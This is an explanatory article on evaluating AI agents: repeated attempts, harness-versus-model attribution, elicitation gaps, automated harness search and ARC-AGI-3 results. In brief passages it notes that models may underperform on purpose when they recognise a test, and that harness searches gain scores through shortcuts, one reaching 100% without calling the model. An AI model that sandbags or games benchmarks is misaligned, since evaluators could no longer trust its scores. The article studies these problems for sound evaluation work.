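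Coverage is the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, and it is only useful to someone who can identify that attempt. This experiment used the benchmark's tests to identify successful attempts, but a programmer fixing a new bug seldom already has tests for the fix.

The difference was much larger on math problems without an automatic check. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they chose one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model almost always produced the right answer at least once, but these methods usually failed to select it.

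Even a fairly good checker can set a low limit on the success rate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the user submits the first answer it accepts. With p = 5%, 1,000 attempts produce 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 50 correct answers and 95 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 34% of the time. Fourteen attempts give a 31% chance of success, instead of the 51% a perfect checker would give, and no number of attempts can raise it above 34%. Once the success rate is close to that limit, money spent on a better checker will raise it more than money spent on further attempts.

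### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. On a real benchmark some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, so a failed first attempt is a sign that the second will probably fail too. Roberts and colleagues prove that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula overstates the benefit of repetition whenever tasks differ in difficulty. In all three of these made-up benchmarks, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average:

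| Chance of success on each task | Coverage with 14 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 5% on every task | 51% |
| Near zero on most tasks, higher on a few | 21% |
| 50% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% |

In the middle row, the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9. A beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and Roberts and colleagues also use one. The error can be large. On SWE-bench Lite, the formula predicts coverage of almost exactly 100% from the average of 15.9% and 250 attempts, but the measured coverage was 56%.

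Attempts at the same task can also depend on each other. If an agent starts from the files or notes that its last attempt left behind, it may avoid or compound an earlier mistake. Starting each attempt from a fresh copy of the project removes this dependence but not the differences in difficulty.

An evaluator who wants the coverage for k attempts should run more than k of them on each task. If C of N attempts succeed, she can calculate how often a random set of k would contain a success:

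1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "N choose k" is the number of sets of k attempts she could pick from N. Brown and colleagues average this over all the tasks. Their estimate is right on average, whereas putting each task's observed success rate into the simpler formula gives answers that are too low.

### A small model many times or a large one once

Whether a small or a large model does better with the same number of operations depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its 70-billion-parameter version, counting the operations each used. On two sets of math word problems and a set of formal proofs, the small model always had higher coverage for the same compute. On programming contests, the large model almost always did better. They note that operations are a crude measure of cost, since servers can process many attempts at the same problem more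 efficiently than unrelated requests.

They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with every model in the same harness:

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The weakest model solved the most tasks and cost the least. But its score again depends on using the benchmark's tests to find the successful attempt. A user who picked one of the five fixes at random would be back to solving about 16% of the tasks, fewer than either of the other models. The prices and models date from 2024, so the example is useful mainly for its method.

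Some models gain nothing from repetition. On the programming contests, coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, but no model in the Pythia family solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. The result fits Noam Brown's argument that a model needs some ability before extra inference compute can help, though Pythia's success rate may be above zero but too low to show up in 10,000 attempts.

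Both comparisons use already trained models. Roberts and colleagues ask what a developer should train if it knows how much inference compute users will spend. They hold inference compute fixed, so smaller models get more attempts. With 140 billion operations for each token position, for example, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt, a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten and a 1-billion-parameter model gets 70.

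Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and tested them on eight simple tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model than the usual rule recommends, trained on far more than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some models this way, and these did better than conventionally trained ones under the same budgets, even after fine-tuning. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the calculation counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker.

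If the result holds for larger models, whether a model is worth training depends partly on how it will be used. An evaluator who gives every model one attempt would then undervalue a small model meant to be run many times.

### Price and performance on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton, reports cost as well as accuracy for agents on nine benchmarks, including web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. It usually tests a model in both a general harness and one built for the benchmark. This makes it one of the few public sources for comparing models and harnesses at equal cost.

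Gundlach and colleagues, whose finding that harnesses explain more of the variation than models came up earlier, used this data in a regression. They converted each score to log-odds and predicted it from the logarithm of the price and the benchmark:

log-odds of success = constant + b × log(price) + benchmark effect + error

This explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of terms. They then added either a separate effect for each model or a separate effect for each harness, and the harness effects improved the fit more. Adding both, one after the other, gave similar results in either order.

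Adjusting for price avoids crediting a harness with a gain that extra spending usually brings. But the adjustment can also shrink the estimated effect of models. If strong models tend to cost more, the price term captures part of their advantage, and the model effects include only the rest. The finding is therefore about performance for the money, and doesn't imply that a buyer with no budget limit would gain more from changing her harness than from changing her model.

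In the strongest cases, a specialist harness matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to roughly two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year. The three mature harnesses that Liu and Han tested differed in cost by only a factor of three to four with one model, so a buyer who already has a good harness should expect much less than a hundredfold saving.

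The effect of switching to a specialist harness also varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific research, the switch consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, some models improved in both respects, but others became less accurate, more expensive or both.

Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass. Claude Opus carried it out and reviewed it under their guidance. Nearly all their comparisons use the same general harness as a baseline, and the other harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Most of the specialist harnesses ran on only one benchmark, and their designers may have fitted them too closely to it. If so, the gains wouldn't carry over to other work.

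### A second analysis of the same leaderboard

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analyzed 29,923 attempts from the same leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. It predicted success or failure on each task from the model, the harness, the benchmark, the task and most of the interactions between them, but did not include price. Across all nine benchmarks, models and harnesses were equally likely to have the larger overall effect.

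The standard deviation of the model effects was 0.78 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.07. For harnesses it was 0.79, but with an interval of 0.06 to 1.74. A harness one standard deviation better than average probably multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, but the factor could be from 1.06 to 5.7, so harnesses might hardly matter or might matter much more than models.

The interval is so wide because 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark. If one of these harnesses does well, the data can't show whether it is good in general or just a good match for that benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, but their ranking of harnesses above models doesn't reflect the uncertainty it causes.

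The two analyses don't necessarily contradict each other, because only one adjusts for price. They also define a model differently. Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two models. Counting effort as part of how a model is used would probably reduce the model's share.

Hardy and colleagues found somewhat stronger evidence that the harness affects which tasks an agent solves. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. Liu and Han found the opposite on hard coding tasks, but they compared three mature harnesses. The harnesses on the leaderboard are more varied, which could explain the difference.

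Adding tasks to the leaderboard would not settle the question. Hardy and colleagues estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and find values from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise any of these by at most about 0.10, because the ranking would still depend on the two or three harnesses that happened to be tested. Running the same harnesses on several benchmarks, at two or three fixed budgets per task, would provide more useful data. An evaluator could then see whether a harness is better in general, better on one kind of work, or just more expensive.

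## Estimating what untried methods could still add

Every comparison covers only the methods that someone tried. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach if used in the best possible way. Nobody knows what that way is, so evaluators can't measure the gap directly. They can only put more effort into elicitation and see how far the score rises.

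This makes a measured score a lower bound. A model that fixes 40% of a set of bugs in one harness can fix about that many, and may fix more in a better harness. In the GAIA study, an evaluator who tried only the simple loop would have missed a third of what Claude Opus 4.7 could do on the harder questions. The bound holds only if the model did the work, so it fails if the answers leaked or the harness solved the tasks by itself.

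### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

The gap matters most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. Although one success is enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of server, a hundred failures don't rule it out, because an attacker may have better methods than the ones tried.

A mistake also has different consequences for buyers and developers. A buyer with a poor harness loses some performance but can soon switch, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back when someone finds a better harness. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with the organization SaferAI, argued that any assessment of a stolen or openly released model should allow for later improvements. They tried to estimate how fast these accumulate but concluded that the data were insufficient.

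*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them. It also says the best argument for restricting access is that a developer who can't tell what others will get out of a model has reason to be careful about who uses it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and argues that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one test configuration unless it explains how those abilities were elicited.

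Developers often promise thorough elicitation in their safety policies without showing that it is thorough enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one policy half marks on this point. The policy lists prompting, fine-tuning and tool use, but doesn't compare them with the effort a real attacker would make.

### Low and high effort on one model

The simplest estimate compares a quick attempt with the best published result for the same model. For *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues built a plain harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

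So the low-effort score was at least 29 points below what was achievable. Pimpale and colleagues note that top harnesses usually give the model more freedom or more inference compute, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of the 29 points therefore came from extra compute, and some from the developers' knowledge of SWE-bench tasks.

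They then forecast scores for January 2026 at both levels of effort. The forecasts were 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap is smaller on Cybench probably because far fewer people had worked on harnesses for it, rather than because better harnesses help less with cybersecurity. "High effort" means only the highest effort so far, and many tests of dangerous abilities have no public leaderboard on which dozens of teams compete.

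### Automatic search with Meta-Harness

An evaluator who can't wait for dozens of teams can have an AI agent write and test harnesses. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, published such a method in March 2026. The model under test stays fixed, and a second agent, the proposer, rewrites the code around it:

1. Run a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks. Save the code, the scores and a full log of every attempt in a folder.
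2. Let the proposer (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) read whatever it wants in that folder and work out why earlier harnesses failed.
3. Have it write one or more new harnesses.
4. Discard any that crash in a quick check.
5. Run the others on the search tasks and save everything in the same folder.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best.

A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Earlier methods of this kind gave the proposer only scores or short summaries. In a text-classification test, the median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the full logs and about 35% when it had only scores or summaries.

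For coding agents, Lee and colleagues used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and started from two strong open harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus-KIRA | Best hand-built harness | Meta-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 74.7 | 81.8 (ForgeCode) | 76.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 (Goose) | 37.6 |

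With Haiku, the search found a harness that beat every harness on the leaderboard. With Opus 4.6, it improved on its starting point by 1.7 points, or between one and two tasks, but stayed 5 points behind ForgeCode. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. If that score is right, Opus 4.6 can score at least 5 points higher than it did with the harness their search found.

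In one search, the first six new harnesses all scored below the starting one. The proposer noticed that the first two shared a prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and concluded that this had led the agent to delete files it still needed. The seventh harness, which was the best of the run, left the existing code unchanged and gave the model a list of the available files, programming languages and memory before its first step. Someone who had stopped after six rounds would have reported that the starting harness could not be improved.

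### Agentic Harness Engineering

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, used GPT-5.4 in every role, so the model rewrote its own harness. They started with only a command-line tool and kept the parts of the harness in separate files. These parts included the prompt, the tools, the long-term memory, and the middleware, which controls what happens between the model's steps. For every edit, the agent had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. After the next run, the program compared the predictions with the results and reversed edits that hadn't worked.

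After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex scored 71.9% with the same model. The agent was much better at predicting which tasks would be fixed than which would break. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed in the next round, but only 12% of the tasks it expected to break did break, and it failed to predict most of the tasks that broke.

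The final harness probably wasn't the best one within reach. It solved 53.3% of the 30 hardest tasks, while the starting harness with only the new memory added solved 63.3%. With only 30 tasks, that lead is uncertain. Lin and colleagues attribute it to overlap among the new parts, several of which made the agent recheck its work and used up its time. Most of the benchmark's tasks are of medium difficulty, and the search had settled on a harness that suits those.

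### How a search inflates its own result

Both of these Terminal-Bench searches tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks they used to report its score. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a benchmark too small to split, and they checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks. But tuning and scoring on the same tasks can inflate the score even without copying.

Part of the excess is luck. Suppose ten new harnesses are all as good as the old one. With 89 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, as in Liu and Han's reruns, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The best of ten such scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the search will appear to gain about 4 points. With two runs of each harness, the false gain is about 3 points. Scoring the winner on a new run removes this error.

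Rerunning a harness on the same tasks can't show whether it has been overfitted to them. Overfitting is worse when there are few tasks. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites experiments by Hu and Tang in which an agent kept each change that raised its score. With 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on new tasks, but the gap was far smaller with 256 tasks.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of a search's gain is real. They compare four versions of an agent:

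- the original harness, with score S₀
- the original harness with as much inference compute as the new one uses, with score S₁
- the new harness with every detected shortcut switched off, with score S₂
- the new harness as the search left it, with score S₃

The gain S₃ − S₀ then splits into S₃ − S₂ from shortcuts, S₁ − S₀ from extra compute, and a remainder, S₂ − S₁, which may be a real improvement. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews its findings. They will miss some shortcuts, so the remainder is an upper limit on the real improvement.

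One search raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 points. About 6 points came from shortcuts, 6 from extra compute, and up to 15 from a better harness. Across the 21 searches with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The searches used three methods, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering.

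These averages depend heavily on the benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, a search with a model of 0.8 billion parameters reached 100% by writing a 503-line program that listed where objects usually are and never called the model. That score doesn't measure the model's ability, so it isn't a lower bound on it. Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in four of the five significant SWE-bench searches, but two of those four harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks.

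Tuning to particular tasks is sometimes reasonable. An attacker with one target will tune to that target, and a safety evaluator may want to know what the model can do with that much help. The evaluator then has to decide how much knowledge a person or a proposer can build into the harness before its score stops being evidence about the model. A list of answers is clearly too much, but a hint to check which programs are installed seems acceptable.

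### Keeping tasks out of the search

The usual protection is to score the final harness on tasks that the search never touched. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, released a benchmark in August 2026 that enforces this. Its purpose is to test how well AI models improve harnesses, and it divides each set of tasks into three parts:

- The searching agent can study the development tasks (20%) in full, including logs of every attempt.
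- For the validation tasks (40%), it receives only a total score, which it can use to choose among candidates.
- It never gets access to the test tasks (40%). A separate server runs the one harness it nominates three times on each and averages the results.

The agent may run the equivalent of four full passes over the development tasks and four over the validation tasks. The server enforces these limits, so the result doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Ursekar and colleagues also rescored identical harnesses to measure how much scores vary by chance, and they treat differences smaller than that as ties.

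In most of the runs, the best validation score was higher than the final test score. The agent may have picked a candidate that scored well by chance, or the test tasks may have been harder. Ursekar and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

They also ran existing harnesses on the same test tasks with the same model, so we can see how much each search missed. The middle column gives the best average result among ten searching agents, converted from the normalized gains in the paper:

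| Task set | Starting harness | Best search result | Best existing harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |

On Terminal-Bench, the best search ended about 15 points below OpenCode, a publicly available harness. It closed 60% of the gap between the starting harness and OpenCode, while a typical search closed only about a quarter. The starting harness was deliberately simple, so a search that began with OpenCode would presumably have ended higher.

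The result also depends on which AI system does the searching. On OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 eliminated about 60% of the starting harness's errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra eliminated 7% in Codex and 14% in OpenCode. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5.6 Terra could have concluded that the model under test was already near its limit.

Test tasks from the same benchmark can't expose a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that such a shortcut raises both the search score and the test score, while one that works on a single task raises the search score above the test score. For example, if the correct option is usually C throughout a benchmark, a harness that always picks C will score well on both the search and test tasks. Detecting this requires tasks from another source or a close reading of the harness's code.

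### Whether the gains carry over

Gains seem to carry over to other models more easily than to other kinds of work. Lin and colleagues used their final harness, unchanged, with three models from other developers, and the models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 5.1 to 10.1 points. They take this as a sign that the harness contains general engineering knowledge. But these were the same 89 tasks used to develop the harness, and any hints it contained about them would also help other models. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks were new, the final harness scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, though the final harness used 12% fewer tokens.

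Lee and colleagues have better evidence of transfer, in tasks other than coding. They used one model and 250 problems to search automatically for a way to choose solved examples that help a model with olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, the method they found raised the average score of five models, four of which were not used in the search, from 34.1% to 38.8%. Ordinary keyword search over the same examples reached 37.5%, so the new method added 1.3 points over keyword search. A harness for classifying text also averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best existing method.

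*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that improvements to a harness helped less on tasks that were less similar to the ones used to develop them. An agent improved the harness on three tasks that involve making computer systems run faster. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, and by 0.03 with a different model, with no clear gain on unrelated tasks. A wider selection of tasks might have produced a more general harness.

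A small general change can sometimes help across environments. Rodionov changed one instruction so that an agent would stop and report when it was stuck. A script then repeated the goal and let the agent continue. Scores rose by 1 to 7 points on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and mostly rose on a set of mazes, but barely changed on Terminal-Bench. The agent also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

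Any gain from searching for a better harness may come from the extra computation the search uses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Agentic Harness Engineering with plain repetition on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each five runs per task. When the agents had no access to the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2% across three models. The rewritten harness scored 67.4%, while five attempts with the original harness scored 72.3% when the model chose the attempt it judged best. When the tests could be used to pick out a successful attempt, five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks, more than the search did. The exception was long games with unfamiliar rules, where rewriting the harness for each game beat repeated refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on another set.

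Repeated attempts are therefore a sensible first method for a safety evaluator. They take less effort than a search, and a high score from many attempts is a realistic warning because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

Prompts and harnesses can fail to bring out an ability for reasons that have little to do with skill. The model may refuse, misunderstand the format, or do worse on purpose because it has recognized a test. Fine-tuning can get past these obstacles, because it rewards the model for doing the task instead of asking it to. The check works as follows:

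1. Find the best score that prompting and harness work can reach.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a modest number of solved examples, and keep the test tasks out of the training data.
3. Run the copy in the same harness on the test tasks.
4. Fine-tune a weaker model, which is known to lack the skill, on the same examples.

If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples sharply improves a copy of the model but not a weaker model, the original model probably had most of the ability already, and the prompts hadn't brought it out. If both improve about equally, the examples may have taught the skill. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) cites studies in which prompting and fine-tuning brought out different fractions of what a model could do, so neither method replaces the other.

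The fine-tuned copy is a new model, so its score can't simply stand in for the original's. But anyone who has stolen or downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune them, so the copy's score is directly relevant in those cases. If users can reach the model only through a service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, the copy's score is mainly a warning that better prompts may exist.

A failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that fine-tuning can't help, since the examples may have been poor or the training badly set up. The result can also depend on the harness. In Thangarajah and colleagues' tests, one model lost most of what it had gained from fine-tuning when they moved it to a harness it hadn't been trained in.

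### What a finite search can show

If the final tasks were new and the model did the work, a search can show that the model reaches a certain score at a certain cost, but it can't rule out a better method. METR's 2024 attempts to improve its GPT-4 agent added only 8 points, but another team might have added more.

Still, a failed search is more convincing when several teams start from different harnesses and end up with similar scores. It also helps to test the searchers on a model that has a much better harness they haven't seen. If they usually close only a quarter of the gap, as on Terminal-Bench, their failure to improve a new model is weak evidence that little improvement is possible.

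An evaluator should report the effort spent, every method tried, and whether the score was still rising at the end. Here is an invented example for a test of hacking ability:

Two engineers worked for three weeks and spent $20,000 on model calls. They started from three public harnesses and tested 40 versions. On 200 tasks kept out of the search, the best version so far solved 22% after 10 had been tested, 29% after 20 and 33% after 40. The last version solved 41% when given ten attempts per task. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 500 examples solved 36% in one attempt. The engineers did not try having several agents work together.

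The engineers should save the best version at each stage and score them all on the new tasks only after the search ends, because using those scores to guide the search would turn the new tasks into search tasks. Here each doubling of the number of versions added less than the last, 7 points and then 4, but the score hadn't levelled off. If the developer had promised not to release a model that solves 45% of such tasks, the model would already be within 4 points of that limit with ten attempts, even though a score of 33% on its own would look well below it. Nobody has yet combined repeated attempts with fine-tuning.

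## Attributing progress over time

The best score on a benchmark comes from one model in one harness, and a year later it usually comes from a new model in a new harness. To work out how much each change contributed, researchers need the same two-by-two table as for a single upgrade. The two best scores fill two of its cells, and the other two come from running the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one.

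Published records seldom include the runs needed to separate the model's contribution from that of how it was used. For ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of grid puzzles, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task. It also lists a system from Poetiq, in which Gemini 3 Pro improves its solutions over several rounds, at 54% for $30 per task. A chart of best scores would show only the 54%, and readers couldn't tell from it how much of the 16-point difference came from the model, the repeated rounds, or spending about 14 times as much.

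With all four scores, the exact shares still depend on the order of the swaps and the choice of scale, but one conclusion doesn't. If the evaluator averages the two orders on a scale f, then

model's share − harness's share = f(new model, old harness) − f(old model, new harness)

because the other two scores cancel out. Points, ratios and log-odds all rise when the score rises, so they always agree on which share is larger. The model gets more of the credit if the new model in the old harness beats the old model in the new one.

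### Holding the harness fixed

The new model in the old harness is usually the easier run to get, since old code tends to keep working. Repeating it for each new model gives a series with the harness held fixed. Two harnesses have such a series among the SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with added tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 49.0% |
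| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | |

Scores in each harness rose by about 24 points, and in mini-SWE-agent this took only about nine months. Most of the rise probably comes from better models, though the submissions' settings also differ. Some of it may come from methods that began in harnesses, such as planning, checking work and recovering from errors, which developers now train models to do.

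### Holding the model fixed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) instead held the model fixed across 35 successive releases of one harness and found no significant gain in score. This is a reason not to assume that a harness under constant development is getting better at the tasks. But they tested only one harness, and a test with a fixed model can miss improvements that only later models can use. For example, a model that can't direct several agents at once will gain nothing from a tool for doing so.

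Starting from a plain harness, an old model can gain a great deal. Pimpale and colleagues' figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Guo and colleagues' for Opus 4.5 make a rough four-cell table for SWE-bench Verified:

| | Plain harness | Best public harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% |

The total rise is about 45 points. Changing the model first raises the score from 33% to 76.8%, so the model accounts for 44 points and the harness for 1. Changing the harness first raises the score to 62.2%, so the harness accounts for 29 points and the model for 15. On average, the model's share is larger. However, the plain harnesses in the two rows are different programs, and Pimpale and colleagues' 50-message limit may have lowered the 33% score.

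### What gets in the way

SWE-bench Verified has known faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct fixes, so a model could lose up to 16 points despite solving the problems correctly. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. That exposure raises a new model's score in every harness, so the gain appears in a four-cell table as an improvement in the model, even though it would not help the programmer with the tax bug.

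Training data can also include tasks similar to those in the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). While solving an earlier ARC-AGI task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's color for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark. The foundation believes developers had trained their models on large numbers of similar tasks, whether deliberately or not.

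Scores can also change because the benchmark does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the unpublished ones in the same harness. A series of scores that switched from one set to the other would therefore shift by 5.5 points even if the model and how it was used stayed the same.

Vendors also withdraw old models, so an evaluator should include an open-weight model in every round of tests, because she can save its weights and run it later. If she can no longer run an old model in the new harness, she can still report how much the new model adds in the old harness and how much the new harness adds to the new model. She can't measure how much the new harness would have helped the old model, but she can work out how high that missing score would have to be to change her conclusion, and use results from similar models to judge whether such a score is likely.

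### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. An agent's score on a level is the ratio of the number of actions a person needs to the number the agent takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Commercial models play 55 unpublished games, known as the semi-private set.

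ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that a model's developer designed. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarizes a long history.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the best score on the semi-private set in the standard harness rose from 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to 30.2% for Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day in the Provider Adapter harness. The first results came out before ARC Prize used the name "standard harness", but the published descriptions of the interface are similar.

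| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | missing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The model adds 62 percentage points and the harness then adds 37. The harness adds more only in log-odds, where it contributes about 6.4 and the model about 5.8, and those figures depend on tiny differences in scores near 0% and 100%.

Log-odds are sensitive to small differences between very low scores. If every game had five levels, a model would score about 0.50% by matching a person on the first level of four games and failing everything else. One more or one fewer such level would change the log-odds by 0.2 to 0.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% in March, only 0.3 points below the 0.50% starting score. Starting from that model instead would raise the model's step from 5.8 to 6.7, making it larger than the harness's step.

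The top is just as sensitive. Astra's 62.7% came from the maximum reasoning effort and its 99.9% from the "high" setting. At maximum effort in both harnesses, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. That difference of 1.3 points at the top cuts the harness's step from 6.4 to 3.7, well below the model's. The gain from the harness at each effort setting was:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
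| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 6.7 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 5.4 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 4.0 |

How the points divide between the model and the harness also depends on the effort setting. With Opus 4.6 as the starting point, the model's gain is larger than the harness's at the top three settings and smaller at the other three. The scores don't rise steadily with effort, so some of this variation may be noise. Extra spending doesn't explain the harness's gain, because the 99.9% run cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% run ($26,098).

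### What could fill the missing cell

The harness would get the larger average share only if Opus 4.6 scored above 62.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. The best evidence that it wouldn't comes from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

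Sol fell well short of 62.7%, even though it was much stronger than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists a score of 36.1% for Opus 4.6 on the public games in a harness by Symbolica. Symbolica reported that score itself, and its harness isn't the Provider Adapter, but the score is also well below 62.7%.

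The result from a single game could badly mislead an evaluator. In a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that a harness built around a few known games may not help with others.

One figure in Banwait's table is probably mislabeled, and it would overturn the conclusion if it were right. The table lists GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% in the standard harness, at 99.99% with a provider adapter. But Sol, a later model, reached only 38.3% with the same kind of settings, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 99.99% as the figure in OpenAI's launch post for Astra.

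Measuring progress from July instead of March could reverse the answer. Banwait lists scores of 95.5% for Opus 5 in an open harness called Prime Agent and 100% for an Nvidia system that uses Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Both scores are self-reported and come from the public games. If Opus 5 could do nearly as well on the semi-private games, the older model in a new harness would beat the 62.7% that Astra scored in the standard one. The harness would then account for more of the progress than the model between July and September, though the model would still account for more since March.

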